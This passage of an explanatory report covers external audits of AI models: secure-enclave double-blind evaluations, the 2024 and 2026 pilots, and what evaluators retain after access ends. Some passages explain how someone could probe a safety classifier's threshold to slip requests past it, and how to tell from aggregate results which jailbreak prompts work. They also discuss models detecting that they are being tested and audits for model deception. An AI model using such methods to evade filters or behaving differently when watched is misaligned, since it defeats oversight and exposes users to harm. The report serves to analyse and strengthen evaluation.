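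This method prevents most copying, apart from notes and photographs, but it does the least to limit what evaluators learn. Someone who spends months reading internal documents and talking to engineers will remember far more than someone who received a set of answers. The developer may also be able to see the evaluators' tests, because the tests run on its equipment.

### How a secure enclave works

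An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer loads a model into it, the evaluator loads the test questions, and neither sees what the other has supplied. Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation. It works in five steps:

1. **Checking the hardware.** The chip contains secret numbers that its manufacturer burned into it. It uses a key derived from them to sign a report with a digital fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave. Both sides check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that the report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
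2. **Releasing the keys.** The report includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses this key to open an encrypted connection that only the checked enclave can read, and sends its material through it. In other designs, the parties upload encrypted files beforehand and release the decryption keys after the check.
3. **Running the test.** The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved. The chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, so a cloud provider that inspected the memory would see scrambled data.
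4. **Returning the agreed result.** The evaluator receives only what the approved code releases, such as the percentage of harmful answers.
5. **Withdrawing the keys.** The enclave shuts down and the chip destroys the temporary key. Nobody can then read whatever data remains.

The third step is difficult if the code contains secrets, such as a new way of running a model efficiently. Each side can hide parts of its code from the other if the enclave checks that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

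The party that starts the enclave can also switch it off, but has no other special privilege. A developer that wants to be able to stop a test immediately should therefore host the enclave itself. An evaluator worried about interference would prefer to be the host. If the evaluator hosts, the developer can't switch the enclave off but can still refuse to approve any further code.

Enclaves reduce the need for trust but do not remove it. The cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to read the data, unless the chip's secrets leaked or the approved software had a flaw. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves with side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a calculation takes.

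### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial, which was essentially a rehearsal. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

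Each organisation also prepared a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher could use the mock versions to write the test without seeing the originals. Staff from both organisations then reviewed and approved the code.

Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this was spent waiting for the computers. At that rate, a researcher who revised a test 20 times would need more than nine hours of joint meetings.

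The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave, but not that either would trust the enclave with a real secret. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the exercise did not protect actual confidential material. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

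Google took that step in 2026, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions from the benchmark maker MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to Trask and colleagues, the enclave adds less than 5% to the computation.

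Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the pilot ran it on an H100. A larger model would need many chips working together, and the timing of the messages between them could reveal information about the model. The 2024 team listed this as an unsolved problem.

Google also owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators could not treat the cloud provider as a neutral party. They relied more on the chip manufacturers and on their own checks of the software. An enclave in another company's cloud would have given them stronger protection.

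### What the evaluator still has afterwards

All four methods let a developer close the channel. They differ more in which copies the evaluator can keep and how much it learns.

| Method | How access ends | Copies that may remain | What the evaluator still knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | The developer disables the account | Prompts and answers | How the model responded |
| Expiring credentials | The server rejects them after the end date | Anything the evaluator downloaded before then | Depends on what the credentials opened |
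| Developer's machines | The developer collects the computer and building pass | Notes or photographs | Anything the evaluator saw or heard |
| Secure enclave | The enclave shuts down | The agreed result and the evaluator's own questions | How well the model did on those questions |

An enclave puts the tightest limit on what an evaluator retains because it can withhold the individual answers. If an evaluator sends 200 prompts and learns only how many produced a harmful answer, the total has 201 possible values and carries less than 8 bits of information. A list of the 200 separate outcomes could carry 200 bits.

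But the evaluator wrote the prompts and can work out which ones succeed by comparing totals from several runs. If 14 of the 200 prompts produce harmful answers, and the total falls to 13 when the evaluator removes one prompt and repeats the test, that prompt probably works. A developer could prevent this by limiting the number of runs or adding a little random noise to each total, though noise would make the audit less precise.

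Even the total number of successful prompts can be useful to an adversary. If all 200 prompts use the same trick and 150 succeed, the evaluator leaves knowing that the trick works. The enclave cannot hide this without also hiding the finding the audit was meant to produce.

### Changing keys, tests and settings after a departure

A developer can make some of a former overseer's knowledge useless by changing the secrets that person knows. This works best for passwords and encryption keys, because knowing the old one doesn't help anyone guess a new random one. The developer has to give the new key to every person and program that still needs it, and any program left out will stop working. The secrets inside an enclave's chip can't be changed because the manufacturer sets them permanently, so if they leaked, the owner might have to replace the chip.

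Evaluators face the reverse problem when an employee joins a developer, because the employee may remember test questions that the new employer could use in training. Trask and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and others, which found that leaked questions inflate scores more in larger models, so the damage could grow with each generation of models.

The former employee will not have seen new questions, but will still know what kinds of question the evaluator tends to ask. With new questions, the evaluator cannot compare results directly with earlier ones unless it also runs the questions on some older models, which requires continued access to those models. Good tests, such as the UK institute's Zero Energy, also take months to build.

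Changing a monitoring setting restores less protection than changing a key. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks anything above 80. A former evaluator who remembers the limit could try to word a request so that it scores 79. If the developer lowers the limit to 70, the filter blocks that request but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with its new classifier for Fable 5.

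The former evaluator could also search for the new limit as a paying customer. Someone who could control the scores exactly could find it in about seven attempts by halving the remaining range each time. Real attackers would need more because they cannot see the scores. The developer could vary the limit at random, which would help as a new seed does in the guarded-sites example. But if the filter regularly misses dangerous requests in one language, changing the limit will not correct that.

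### Whether restricted access makes audits weaker

An account for querying a hosted model is the easiest kind of access to revoke, but many evaluators consider it inadequate. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested, whether stated or not, affects every black-box result. In one analysis, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into text and found signs of such awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test.

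Apollo Research asks for access to a model's activations and for versions of the model that evaluators can train further. It also wants evaluators to be able to suppress the model's internal representation of being in a test, if the developer does this in its own testing. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, partly because a harmful change can remain after the evaluator's account is closed. A developer could reduce this risk by letting evaluators modify a separate copy on its own servers and deleting the copy afterwards.

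Deeper access improves an audit more for some questions than for others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors in three tasks. They varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the target model it could see. For two tasks, they measured the probability that the auditor would rank a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

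| Task | What helped most | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger auditor | More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger auditors; deeper access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect that a developer has substituted the answer to a different question | Deeper access | About 0.5 with the model's yes-or-no output alone, however many queries the auditor made |
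| Detect lies by language models | Access to one internal layer | 0.92 with that layer and 100 transcripts; 0.90 without it and with 3,000 transcripts |

For the first task, a developer could allow more queries instead of giving access to the model's internals. For lie detection, it could reveal only the layer closest to the output, because each deeper layer improved the average score by 0.01 or less. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, the auditor scored 0.98.

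These results do not establish how much access an auditor of the most advanced models needs. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs. The lie detectors were trained on replies that the researchers had already labelled as lies or honest, and an auditor may not have such labelled examples for a new model. When Goyal and colleagues tried the detectors on unfamiliar kinds of lie, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds deeper access lowered the score. Even an auditor with full access may therefore miss a form of deception that nobody has documented.

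Privacy-preserving tools could reduce the trade-off between secrecy and depth of testing. A lie detector could read a model's activations inside an enclave and release only a score, giving the evaluator the benefit of white-box access without revealing the internals. Apollo Research agrees that deeper access is compatible with protecting trade secrets, but leaves the technical details to future research. An enclave would also address part of the US government's case for testing models before its allies do, because a foreign institute could test a model without holding a version of it that might leak.

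So far, little of this has been done. Google's pilot kept the questions hidden from the model's owner and the model hidden from the testers, but the testing consisted only of sending prompts and scoring the answers. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use the same software, and it plans to draw on them for voluntary standards.

Enclaves suit tests that an evaluator can write in advance. They are much less useful for open-ended investigation, where a researcher may want to follow up a strange answer immediately. An agent that needs the internet is also hard to test in an enclave designed to stop data from leaving. No enclave can show whether a developer ignored a warning from its own staff. To find that out, evaluators have to read internal documents and talk to employees, and they will remember what they learn.
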